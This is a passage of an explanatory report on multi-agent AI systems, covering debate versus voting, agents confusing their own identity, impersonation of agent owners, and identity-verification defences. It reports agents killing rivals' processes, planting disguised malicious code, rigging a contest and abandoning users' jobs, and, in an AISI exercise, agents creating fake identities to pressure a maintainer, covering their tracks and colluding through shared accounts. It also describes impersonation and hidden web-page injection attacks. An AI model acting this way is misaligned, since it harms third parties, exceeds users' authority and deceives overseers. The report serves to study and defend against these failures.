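Agents could avoid this trade-off by discounting reports that contradict several independent observations, but looking into those that add a new observation. A scout's lie conflicts with what other scouts have seen of the same place. The report about the dam conflicts only with the others' conclusion, because nobody else has any information about the dam. This approach wouldn't stop a liar that invents facts only it could have seen. To catch such lies, the group needs outside evidence or a record of how reliable the source has been.

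Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this purpose. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who manipulate others risk their reputations. Agents mostly have no equivalent. However, Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests, which suggests that better judgement can improve both results even if making agents uniformly more or less trusting cannot.

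### Discussion and voting at equal cost

A group of agents often beats a single agent, but it also uses more computation. A fairer comparison is with repeated sampling, where one model answers the question several times without discussion and the majority answer is used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies using this comparison. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. On average, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single-agent baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

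One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that debate can look better than it is when it is compared only with a single answer. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a simple vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this when all the agents have the same prompt. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the shared prompt and *H* the transcript of the discussion. If no agent has any evidence beyond *X*, then *I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0, so the transcript contains no information about the answer that was not already in the prompt. Discussion can still help a model reason better, but so can letting one model think for longer.

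Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also derives when a round of discussion makes agents more accurate. Suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right one becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, the share changes by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, so it rises only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents who saw the others' answers corrected 19.3% of their stable wrong answers and changed 20.1% of their stable right answers to wrong ones. At these rates the threshold is 49%, so discussion would improve accuracy only if fewer than about half of the agents were right to begin with. The threshold is approximate, because both probabilities depend on how many of the other agents are right.

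Experiments with equal budgets mostly find that discussion among agents is no more accurate than a vote over answers produced separately. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 23 small models, three agents that debated for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. They did no better than a vote over nine separate answers, and on one benchmark they did 2.3 points worse. Hao and colleagues found that a vote after discussion was right on 77.35% of all questions, the same as a vote after each agent had reconsidered alone, although the discussion used 57% more tokens.

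Debate sometimes beats majority voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that a listing did not state outright. When both methods used ten model calls, debate was more accurate, particularly on harder items. But agents in a debate also read each other's messages, so debate can use more compute for the same number of calls.

Groups have a clearer advantage when agents can divide the work. Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm of 45 agents with independent agents in a search for software flaws. The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with only 12 found by both, so using both methods could be worthwhile. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the swarm's finds were outside it. In the code that both searched, the swarm was no cheaper per flaw, but it found different ones. The swarm's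 agents also reviewed each other's findings, but the experiment did not measure how much this contributed.

According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that teams of agents do well when a task splits into independent parts, however difficult the task is. In a financial analysis, for example, separate agents can read the news reports and the company filings.

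### How well the remedies work

Collecting agents' answers before discussion helps only if the group then counts those answers as votes. In the study by Choi and colleagues, doing so was 3 percentage points more accurate than debate. Pappu and colleagues also collected opinions beforehand, but they took the vote after the discussion, and the agents still compromised. Counting early answers does not help in hidden-profile tasks, because agents base those answers on shared facts that are misleading. Across the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested, only 8% to 22% of answers were right before discussion.

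Mixing base models moderately improves a team's ability to correct its mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. A different model can also make a better reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others' answers marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and tends to overrate models from its own company. But strong models from different companies also share errors, so a reviewer from another company is not fully independent.

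Telling agents to think for themselves does little without some way of knowing which agents are right. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to adopt another agent's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. They then used the answer key to pick out agents that were right but likely to give in. Telling these agents to stay independent raised their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. A real group has no answer key, but it can sometimes run a test, look up a record or ask a human. The experiment suggests how much such outside evidence could help, though it did not test any checking tool.

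The largest measured gains come from changing how agents share information. Li and colleagues tried a two-stage procedure. In the first two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Then each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The table compares this procedure's accuracy with that of other arrangements on the same 18 tasks.

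| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Free discussion** | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| **An extra agent summarises each round** | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| **Exchange facts, then decide** | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| **Each agent must disclose everything** | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Full disclosure worked best here, but these agents had only a handful of facts and nothing to keep private. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox should not paste its contents into a group chat. The two-stage procedure is easier to use in practice because each agent chooses which facts to share, but this means an agent could still leave out an important one.

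Appointing a dissenter can raise or lower a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a smaller set of tasks rose from 23% to 49%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had reached 89% without a dissenter, fell to 31%. An agent that has to object to everything can disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well.

It would make more sense to protect an agent that has a real objection. The two-stage procedure comes close, because every agent must give a reason against the leading option before anyone votes. In the evacuation example, the agent that knows about the dam would have to give a reason against West City before the others voted.

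## Agents that confuse themselves with other agents

An agent can weigh other agents' opinions sensibly only if it knows which opinions are its own. Identity confusion is an agent's mistake about which messages, roles or actions are its own, and it can happen without anyone deceiving the agent. An agent can mistake its own messages for another agent's, which may lead it to count its own opinion twice. It can also mistake someone else's text for its own and skip the checks it would apply to text from others. Or it can adopt its partner's role and start working for the partner's side instead of its own.

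*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes assistants that begin by explaining a subject and slide into telling the user what to do. Such a change of role is not identity confusion, because the assistant exceeds its own role without taking over anyone else's.

### Flux and its supposed twin

The clearest case of an agent mistaking its own messages for another's occurred when Shapira and colleagues were trying to produce an endless loop. Before they set up the relay, a non-owner asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects, and both agents took part. Flux's posts were tagged with its Discord user ID, and when Flux read them back, it thought a second instance of itself had written them.

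Flux mistook its own messages for replies from another Flux and concluded that it was "the same agent in two session contexts or forked from identical workspace state". It began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed other Flux's. Ash recognized the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion by itself and ended the conversation. Shapira and colleagues do not explain how it resolved the confusion.

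Comparing source code could not have shown Flux whether the other Flux was a separate copy or itself, because the code would have matched either way. Flux would have learned more by writing nothing for a few minutes to see whether the other Flux wrote anything, or by looking up its own user ID.

Shapira and colleagues report no harm from the posted code. But an agent that would refuse to show its files to a stranger has little reason to hide them from what it takes to be a copy of itself, since a copy would already have them. If it posts them in a public channel, everyone else there can read them too.

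### How an agent works out who wrote what

A base model keeps no memory between turns, so it has to infer from the labels in the transcript which messages are its own. This is easy in an ordinary chat, because the software labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, and the model has learned in training that the assistant's messages are its own.

This scheme doesn't fit a shared channel, which has more than two speakers. According to its documentation, OpenClaw puts a sender label at the start of each group message and can add earlier channel messages as background. If an agent's own post is included in that background, it appears among messages from others, labeled with a name or number. The label is accurate, but it helps only if the agent knows that the name or number is its own.

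Flux's conclusion was wrong but reasonable. It saw posts under its own name, about its own projects, in the place where other speakers' messages appear. OpenClaw runs one agent in several sessions, one for each server channel, and a scheduled job can post to a channel from its own session, so a second Flux session could have been posting there. Flux's owner had also taken it down after an earlier incident, so it had been restarted at least once. Writing style did little to distinguish Ash's posts from Flux's, since both agents ran on the same base model.

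The opposite error, mistaking someone else's text for one's own, appeared by accident in an experiment in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025). To keep agents in their roles, the software added a reminder to the end of each agent's previous message. One agent, which was supposed to be booking a hotel room, mistook the reminder for its own writing. It told the hotel that the reservation was confirmed, as hotel staff would, and then added the reminder's heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent."

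Researchers also exploit this error. Shapira and colleagues mention thought token forcing, a technique in which someone writes the start of a model's reasoning and the model continues from there.

### Agents that take over their partner's role

*Echoing* mainly studies the third form. Shekkizhar and colleagues had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers tested 22 customer configurations against three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations. They counted a conversation as echoing if an agent adopted its partner's language, views or goals.

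In one negotiation, the seller offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer agent replied that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller accepted. In another negotiation, a customer agent that was supposed to buy battery cells wrote a sales proposal for 100,000 of them, with a price and a delivery date.

The rates varied enormously between base models. The table gives the range across the three kinds of negotiation.

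| Customer's base model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 64–73% |
| **GPT-4o** | 17–58% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 5–13% |
| **GPT-5** | 2–10% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different. Model size did not predict how often a model echoed, since the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 11.5% of conversations. Reasoning before answering helped little. Models that reasoned echoed 32.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for models that did not, and extra reasoning effort made no difference. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it was a customer agent but then wrote a supplier's proposal.

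The language model GPT-4o did the counting, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues also compared four models as judges on another sample. GPT-4o flagged the fewest conversations, 28% compared with 46% for GPT-4.1, so the true rates could be higher.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that ordinary measures of success hide echoing, because 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal. However, they looked for echoing only in the completed conversations, so they cannot tell from their data whether it makes a deal more likely to fail. The car sale supports their argument better. It counts as a success, although the seller gave up $1,000 because the buyer had started making the dealer's offers. The buyer benefited from its own mistake, at the expense of the seller's owner.

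### Why agents slip

One suspected cause is that the conversation becomes much longer than the instructions. A role description of 200 words makes up half of the context after 200 words of conversation, but only 5% after 3,800. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds and suspected that the models paid less attention to the instructions as the conversation grew. Echoing began at a similar point, after 7.6 turns on average. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, when they slipped out of their roles, did so around the third or fourth turn.

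Training may also draw agents towards the seller's role. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, which is closer to serving a customer than to being one. This fits the finding that customer agents slipped more often than sellers. The sellers ran on only three models, but these included GPT-4o, which often slipped as a customer. The wording of the role may have contributed too, since "customer agent" can also mean someone who works in customer service. But echoing persisted even when the instructions stated that the agent was looking for a room and represented only the customer's interests.

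Neither explanation accounts for the results of another test, in which one agent played a doctor and the other a patient. A patient also receives a service, yet most models did not echo, and the highest rate was 30%. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles distinct. They also admit that echoing is harder to recognise in this test, because a patient may have good reason to discuss test results.

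*ATC* (2026) offers evidence that when agents leave their role, they tend to move towards a teammate's role rather than at random. In a pilot analysis of multi-agent conversations, departures from an agent's own role correlated strongly (*r* = 0.76) with intrusions into another's. Some of this correlation may be built in, since an agent that has taken over a teammate's job has usually stopped doing its own.

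*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Baltaji and colleagues that encouraging agents to debate made their personas less stable. An owner who appoints a dissenter to prevent hasty agreement should therefore check that the agent still holds its assigned position at the end of the discussion.

### Speaker labels and role checks

Since agents rely on labels, software can write them from each agent's own point of view. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) stores a conversation as a list of pairs (*s*, *c*), where *s* is the speaker and *c* the text. Before agent *i* takes its turn, the software replaces *s* with SELF if *s* = *i* and with PARTNER otherwise, leaving the words and their order unchanged. In a larger group, each partner would get its own label.

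Luo and Laban compared this with an ordinary shared transcript, whose labels may not match the point of view of the agent reading it. They paired three models in all nine combinations, with one agent as a client seeking advice and the other responding. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the shared transcript, depending on the pair, and in none with the new labels. An automated judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations with the new labels, so the finding of zero holds only if the annotators were right that these were false alarms.

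Correct labels are unlikely to prevent every slip. Each agent in *Echoing* had its own version of the conversation, with its own messages marked, and many still took over the other side's role. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show how much of the problem labels could solve. Labels should help most with errors like Flux's, where the agent misreads who is speaking, but Luo and Laban tested only conversations between two agents.

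Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to about 9% by making an agent state its role in a separate field before each message. They could not test this on the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most, so the figure should not be compared with the average for all models. The agent writes its role immediately before the message that the role should guide, which is probably why the field works better than the reminder that backfired. Telling agents in their instructions not to adopt the other side's interests helped less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations.

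*ATC* proposes checking every message against the agent's role before it enters the shared conversation, and having the agent rewrite any that do not fit. This could catch a message that is correct but comes from the wrong agent. For example, if a reviewer writes the code it was supposed to review, the code may be fine, but nobody has checked it independently. A strict check could also block useful help. When Doug was teaching Mira to download papers, Mira worked out why the first method had failed, which a strict check might have blocked because Mira was the pupil.

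### One agent in two sessions

Labeling messages correctly is harder when two sessions actually belong to the same agent. In the Hermes agent framework, two people in one channel get separate sessions by default, according to Nous Research's guide, so Bob can talk to the agent without inheriting Alice's history. Suppose the two sessions share memory files, and in Alice's session the agent promises to keep a test server running until Friday. On Wednesday, Bob asks it to shut the server down.

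Bob's session should treat the promise as binding. Alice dealt with one agent, which has one name, one account and one owner, and she could not see how the software divided its work. If a shop assistant promises a customer a refund, the shop can't refuse it the next day because someone else is at the till. People could hardly rely on an agent's promises if they lapsed whenever another session answered.

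Alice has been let down, though Bob's session is not to blame for breaking a promise it had never seen. The failure lies in how the promise was stored. Either Alice's session did not write it to memory, or the owner's set-up did not make other sessions look there. An agent should therefore check its memory for commitments made elsewhere before it takes an action that is hard to undo.

The promise binds Bob's session only if the agent had the authority to make it. Otherwise a non-owner could bind every session by persuading the most compliant one. Shapira and colleagues describe a similar conflict. A researcher named Alex was upset that Ash had named him in a public post, and he got Ash to agree to leave the Discord server. When Ash's owner said it could stay, Ash dropped the promise at once.

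Shared memory also doesn't enable an agent to keep every kind of promise. Ash told Alex that it had deleted his name, and it had removed the name from its memory files. But the conversation was still in its current session's context, and another researcher caught Ash acknowledging that it knew Alex. To keep a promise to forget something, an agent has to clear it from every open session as well as from its files.

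Whether the other session's agreement counts as a second opinion depends on what that session has seen. Suppose both sessions use the same note in memory to judge whether the server is safe to shut down. The note leads both to the wrong answer 8% of the time. Otherwise, each session independently makes a mistake 5% of the time. A single session is then wrong 12.6% of the time, and when both agree, they are wrong 9.0% of the time. The second session catches some careless mistakes, but even a majority vote of a thousand sessions using that note would be wrong at least 8% of the time.

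Bob's session, like any second agent, adds evidence only if it checks something new, for example by logging in to the server and finding a job still running. That discovery would be just as valuable if the first session had made it.

The labels SELF and PARTNER don't cover text from another session of the same agent. If one of Bob's sessions finds another's note reading "I checked the backups" and treats it as its own, it may skip a check it never made. If it treats the note as another agent's, it may count the conclusion as independent. Software could avoid both errors by marking text as from this session, another session of the same agent, or someone else, and by recording what evidence the writer had. A Discord user ID can't distinguish the two sessions, because both post from the same account.

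## Impersonation and unverified authority

Impersonation involves deliberate deception, whereas Flux was mistaken about its own messages. But acting in someone else's name isn't deceptive in itself. Agents do it whenever they answer email for their owners, and this is harmless if the owner has agreed and the recipients know who they are dealing with.

An agent that receives a request has to establish who sent it, whether that sender is allowed to give it orders, and whether the sender's authority covers the requested action. Security engineers call the first check authentication and the other two authorisation. Suppose Chris, who owns the agent Ash, orders it to delete the files of Jarvis, an agent with a different owner. Even if Ash is certain that the order came from Chris and that Chris is allowed to give it orders, it should refuse, because Chris has no authority over Jarvis's files.

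In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues report that some agents didn't check whether people had permission, even when nobody was impersonating anyone. The agents listed directories and created files for researchers with no connection to the owner, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One agent, Jarvis, showed private emails to a researcher named Aditya, who had no right to read or alter them. Jarvis sensibly distinguished between the two, and refused when Aditya then asked it to correct a bank account number in one of the emails.

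### The changed display name

In the study's eighth case, a researcher with no authority over Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash found this suspicious, stopped cooperating and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the impersonation because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes.

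The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted "Chris" as its owner and began preparing to shut the system down. Ash obeyed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory, persona, tool settings and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher also gave Ash a new name and reassigned administrative access by adding instructions to its context.

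It isn't clear whether the damage was permanent. Shapira and colleagues write in their case report that the agent deleted the files, but a caption describes it as modifying them and committing the changes. In a version-control system such as Git, committing a change keeps the earlier version, so the real owner might have been able to restore the files.

Ash's suspicion did not carry over because the private channel started a separate conversation, in which Ash could not see the earlier requests or its own refusal. Ash judged the sender by the display name and a tone that sounded like an owner's.

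The check in the first channel was also limited, because it could only detect someone who changed their name partway through a conversation. Ash could see that the new "Chris" had the same user ID as the person it had just refused. To recognise an impostor it had never met, Ash would have needed Chris's own ID. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel.

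Recording Chris's ID would have helped more than saving the suspicion of one account to memory, because the ID rules out every account except his, including any new ones the attacker opens. But Ash could rewrite its own instructions, so an impostor who fooled it once could have replaced Chris's ID with their own. The ID has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Chris also needs a second way to prove who he is, agreed in advance, in case he loses his account.

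### The false alarm

After the two-week main study, Natalie Shapira used the same trick to test whether agents spread judgements about people. Doug's warning to Mira had given her the idea. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook.

Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. Within minutes, participants in the study were asking Shapira about the message. No real person suffered, since the name of the accused is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. Ash could have recognized the name as a reason to question the story.

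Checking the user ID would have stopped both attacks, but the two orders differ in an important way. The real Chris was entitled to have Ash's memory wiped. He was not entitled to have Ash spread an unsupported accusation about someone else, so Ash should have refused that order even from him. An agent that checks only identity will still defame people for a real owner who is angry or mistaken. (Who is liable for such messages is a separate matter.)

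Ash had earlier refused Sam's request to publish a broadcast on Moltbook that also contained an alarming falsehood. It may have complied this time because the request appeared to come from its owner. But Sam's message also differed in that it contained encoded text and told other agents to send out data.

Recipients of the accusation could not have detected the deception by checking the sender, because the email came from Ash. The false identity was used earlier, in the conversation between Ash and Shapira.

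### Agents that disguise themselves

Agents may refuse when a person asks them to impersonate someone. Shapira challenged one agent to send her an email that appeared to come from her own address. It recognised this as email spoofing and refused, even after she explained that the exercise had no victim. Other experiments show that agents can adopt disguises unprompted when this helps them finish a task.

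Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting jobs on a shared machine. Each had to rewrite a Python program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

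In one run, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent assigned to produce a Rust version planned to make it identify itself as "typescript" in status checks, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would mistake it for the TypeScript version and leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised the script that killed its rivals' processes by naming it like a system health monitor. These disguises relied on the same weakness as the changed display name, since a program can report any name. Anthropic does not report how many runs involved a disguise or how often one worked.

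The endings varied widely between models. Anthropic distinguishes between truces, runs that one agent ended by force by locking the others out, and runs in which all but one agent gave up.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** | Mostly settled within two hours |
| **Mythos 5** | Truce in 98% of runs |

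The figure for Mythos 5 does not mean that its agents were peaceful throughout, because in some runs one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In many of the truces across models, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

Some of the peaceful endings were also questionable. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two accepted defeat and abandoned the jobs their users had given them. A contest is better than a lockout, but the users had not authorised their agents to make a deal that could mean giving up the jobs.

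### False identities in the UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents using false identities against real people. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

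In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by creating several fake identities and using them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

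One agent also left public messages that offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. Anderson classifies this as collusion between agents that were supposed to work independently. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore can't count as nine independent decisions to break the rules.

One agent posed as several people, and several agents used accounts that another had made, so the accounts no longer showed who was behind them. A fixed user ID would have protected Ash, but it would not have revealed either deception.

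AISI's set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is unclear whether they thought their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so mistaking the exercise for fiction can't fully explain what it did.

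### Humans posing as agents

On Moltbook, people can pretend to be agents. New posts require a solved CAPTCHA, but 10a Labs points out in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that a person can solve it by hand or have a language model do it, and then post with an ordinary program.

The platform's early security was even weaker. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the database unprotected. According to the database, about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent, so the name on a post at that time was not evidence of who had written it.

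Li tried to separate human activity from the agents' own by looking at when accounts posted. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their mean. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous. Another 54.8% had a value above 1, which Li attributes to human influence, and the rest were ambiguous. Li also traced six viral phenomena on the platform, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

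However, irregular timing is uncertain evidence of a human. An agent that posts whenever it finishes a task may post irregularly without any prompting, and a person can use a script to post on a schedule. A single interruption can also distort the measure. If an agent posts every four hours but has one gap of 44 hours, its coefficient over 20 intervals is about 1.5, well inside the human range. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study period, so the calculation has to leave that gap out.

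Li's attempts to validate the method had mixed results. After the outage, all agents needed a new login, which required human help. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than usual. But timing had no detectable relationship to promotional content or to the characteristics of the owner's account, two other possible signs of human involvement. Li concludes that these signs reflect different kinds of human influence. The lack of a relationship could also mean that timing doesn't measure human influence very well.

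*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious and limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it. The busiest account in its sample posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation, but the researchers did not verify that the accounts were non-human. The same uncertainty affects other studies that treat Moltbook as a record of agents influencing each other, including the search for mind viruses described earlier.

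For an agent that reads Moltbook, what it is asked to do often matters more than whether a person or another agent is asking. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts and found 81.7% harmless. It classed 1.5% as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills, and such posts are equally dangerous whoever wrote them. It classed another 12.9% as manipulative. This category covers false claims of authority and invented urgency, but 10a Labs warns that it probably includes some innocent posts.

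One person with a script can look like many users who agree, so who is behind an account matters more when an agent treats several accounts as independent opinions. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Li found that four closely coordinated accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened, and 0.5% afterward.

### How a name gives a subagent authority

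A false label can also give an agent influence over a task, even when no one misrepresents who owns the agent. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested orchestrators that had to choose among four subagents. The labels could show a subagent's model, whether it was a top or a cheaper version, or whether it came from the same model family as the orchestrator. Different versions of a task had true, false or hidden labels.

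In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three served the user. In one example, the user wanted to free up disk space with a tool that would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent whose label falsely placed it in the orchestrator's own family. That subagent ran the tool, and another subagent checked the result only after the deletion. The experiment used 30 such scenarios, each in 63 versions, and tested 16 combinations of orchestrator and surrounding software, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

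Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which this answer determined what the agents did rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

Even these differences may not come entirely from the labels. Mao and colleagues write that they can attribute differences to the label because a task can change the label without changing the model behind it. But in the pairs of examples they print, the group of models behind the labels also changes.

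Consulting more subagents helped only partly. In tasks where at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, orchestrators that could choose how many to consult adopted such advice 63.8% of the time, compared with 33.5% when they had to consult all four. With all four answers available, at least one was safer than the dangerous recommendation in 84% of tasks, but a safer answer decided the outcome in only 25%.

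When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky advice in 72% of cases, averaged across the 16 combinations. This figure covers few runs, however. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total. Often there was no contradiction. When orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, 73% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer.

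Mao and colleagues also tested three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three software environments. The defences were hiding the labels, attesting them (proving to the orchestrator that they are genuine), and requiring a check before any change. The table shows the harm score at the end of a run, where lower is better.

| Environment | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check first |
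|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenCode** | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| **OpenClaw** | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| **Pi** | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attesting the labels raised the harm score in all three environments, though only negligibly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that a genuine label makes a risky subagent more credible. A subagent can truthfully show that it runs on a respected model and still have harmful instructions in its context.

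Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, including how often orchestrators recognised a risk. But it raised the final harm score in two of the three environments, as did checking first. Hiding labels also has a drawback when they are accurate, because an orchestrator can't use them to give a difficult job to the strongest model.

### What each identity check proves

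A fixed user ID proves which account sent a message, which would have been enough to expose both false Chrises. Doug and Mira learned little from Andy's reply because the ID does not establish who controls the account. The ID also works only on the platform that issues it, so agents that also use email or another chat service need a different way to recognise the same person there.

Signed messages work across platforms. The sender keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed that exact text. An attacker could still resend an old order, such as "delete the files", so the signed text should include the date, the recipient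 and a number that the software accepts only once.

The software around the model has to verify the signatures on orders. If it only adds "signature valid" to the model's context, an attacker can type the same words. It should block an unsigned order before the model reads it, or at least prevent the model from carrying it out.

An agent identifier is a lasting name or number for one agent, ideally in a register that also lists its owner. It could distinguish Ash from Flux even though both run on the same base model. But the identifier needs to be backed by a signature or something similar. Mao and colleagues cite research in which attackers changed which agents were chosen for a job by forging Agent Cards, the descriptions that agents publish about themselves. An identifier also proves little if agents share accounts or keys, as the agents in the UK tests shared GitHub accounts.

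These checks establish who sent a request, but not what the sender may ask for. A delegation record can do that. It is a signed statement in which a named person grants an agent certain permissions for a certain time. Suppose Chris allows Ash to read and send his email until Friday, and Ash allows Jarvis to read it. Each step may pass on only permissions that the previous one granted, so if *A*₁, *A*₂, ..., *A*ₙ are the permissions granted at each step, the last agent has at most

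*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ ... ∩ *A*ₙ.

Jarvis can read the email but cannot send any, and neither can any agent it brings in. All the permissions expire on Friday. Anyone can trace the record back to Chris if every signature is valid.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed user ID** | Which account sent the message | Who controls the account |
| **Signed message** | Which key signed this exact text | Whether the signer may ask for this |
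| **Agent identifier with a signature** | Which registered agent sent it | Who influenced the agent |
| **Delegation record** | Which person granted the permission, and its limits | Whether that person wants this particular action |

Standards for these methods would let agents from different companies check each other. Shapira and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The announcement listed agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities for standardisation, but did not include a finished standard that companies could adopt.

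### When a verified agent passes on a forged request

Suppose all of these methods are in place, and this time Chris has allowed both agents to read and send his email. Ash reads a web page with a hidden instruction to have Jarvis send a week of Chris's email to an outside address, supposedly because Chris wants a backup. Ash believes this and asks Jarvis to do it.

Jarvis checks the request and finds that the signature is valid, the identifier belongs to Ash, and the delegation record leads back to Chris. All of this is true, but Chris never asked for a backup. Security engineers call a program in Ash's position a confused deputy, because it has real authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The emails about Haman Harasha are an example, because the real Ash sent them on an impostor's order.

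Jarvis would have a better chance of spotting an unauthorised request if Ash had to attach Chris's original signed instruction. If Chris had written "summarise this week's email", Jarvis could see that sending the messages to a stranger was not part of the job. But owners use agents to avoid spelling out every step, and an instruction such as "look after my email" could plausibly include making a backup.

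The software could also record whether Ash had read any outside text before making the request, and Jarvis could be more careful if Ash had. This would catch the web page. However, an agent that handles email or does research reads outside text all the time, so nearly all its requests would carry the same warning. The warning is more useful if it restricts only actions that could do serious damage, such as sending private data to a new address.

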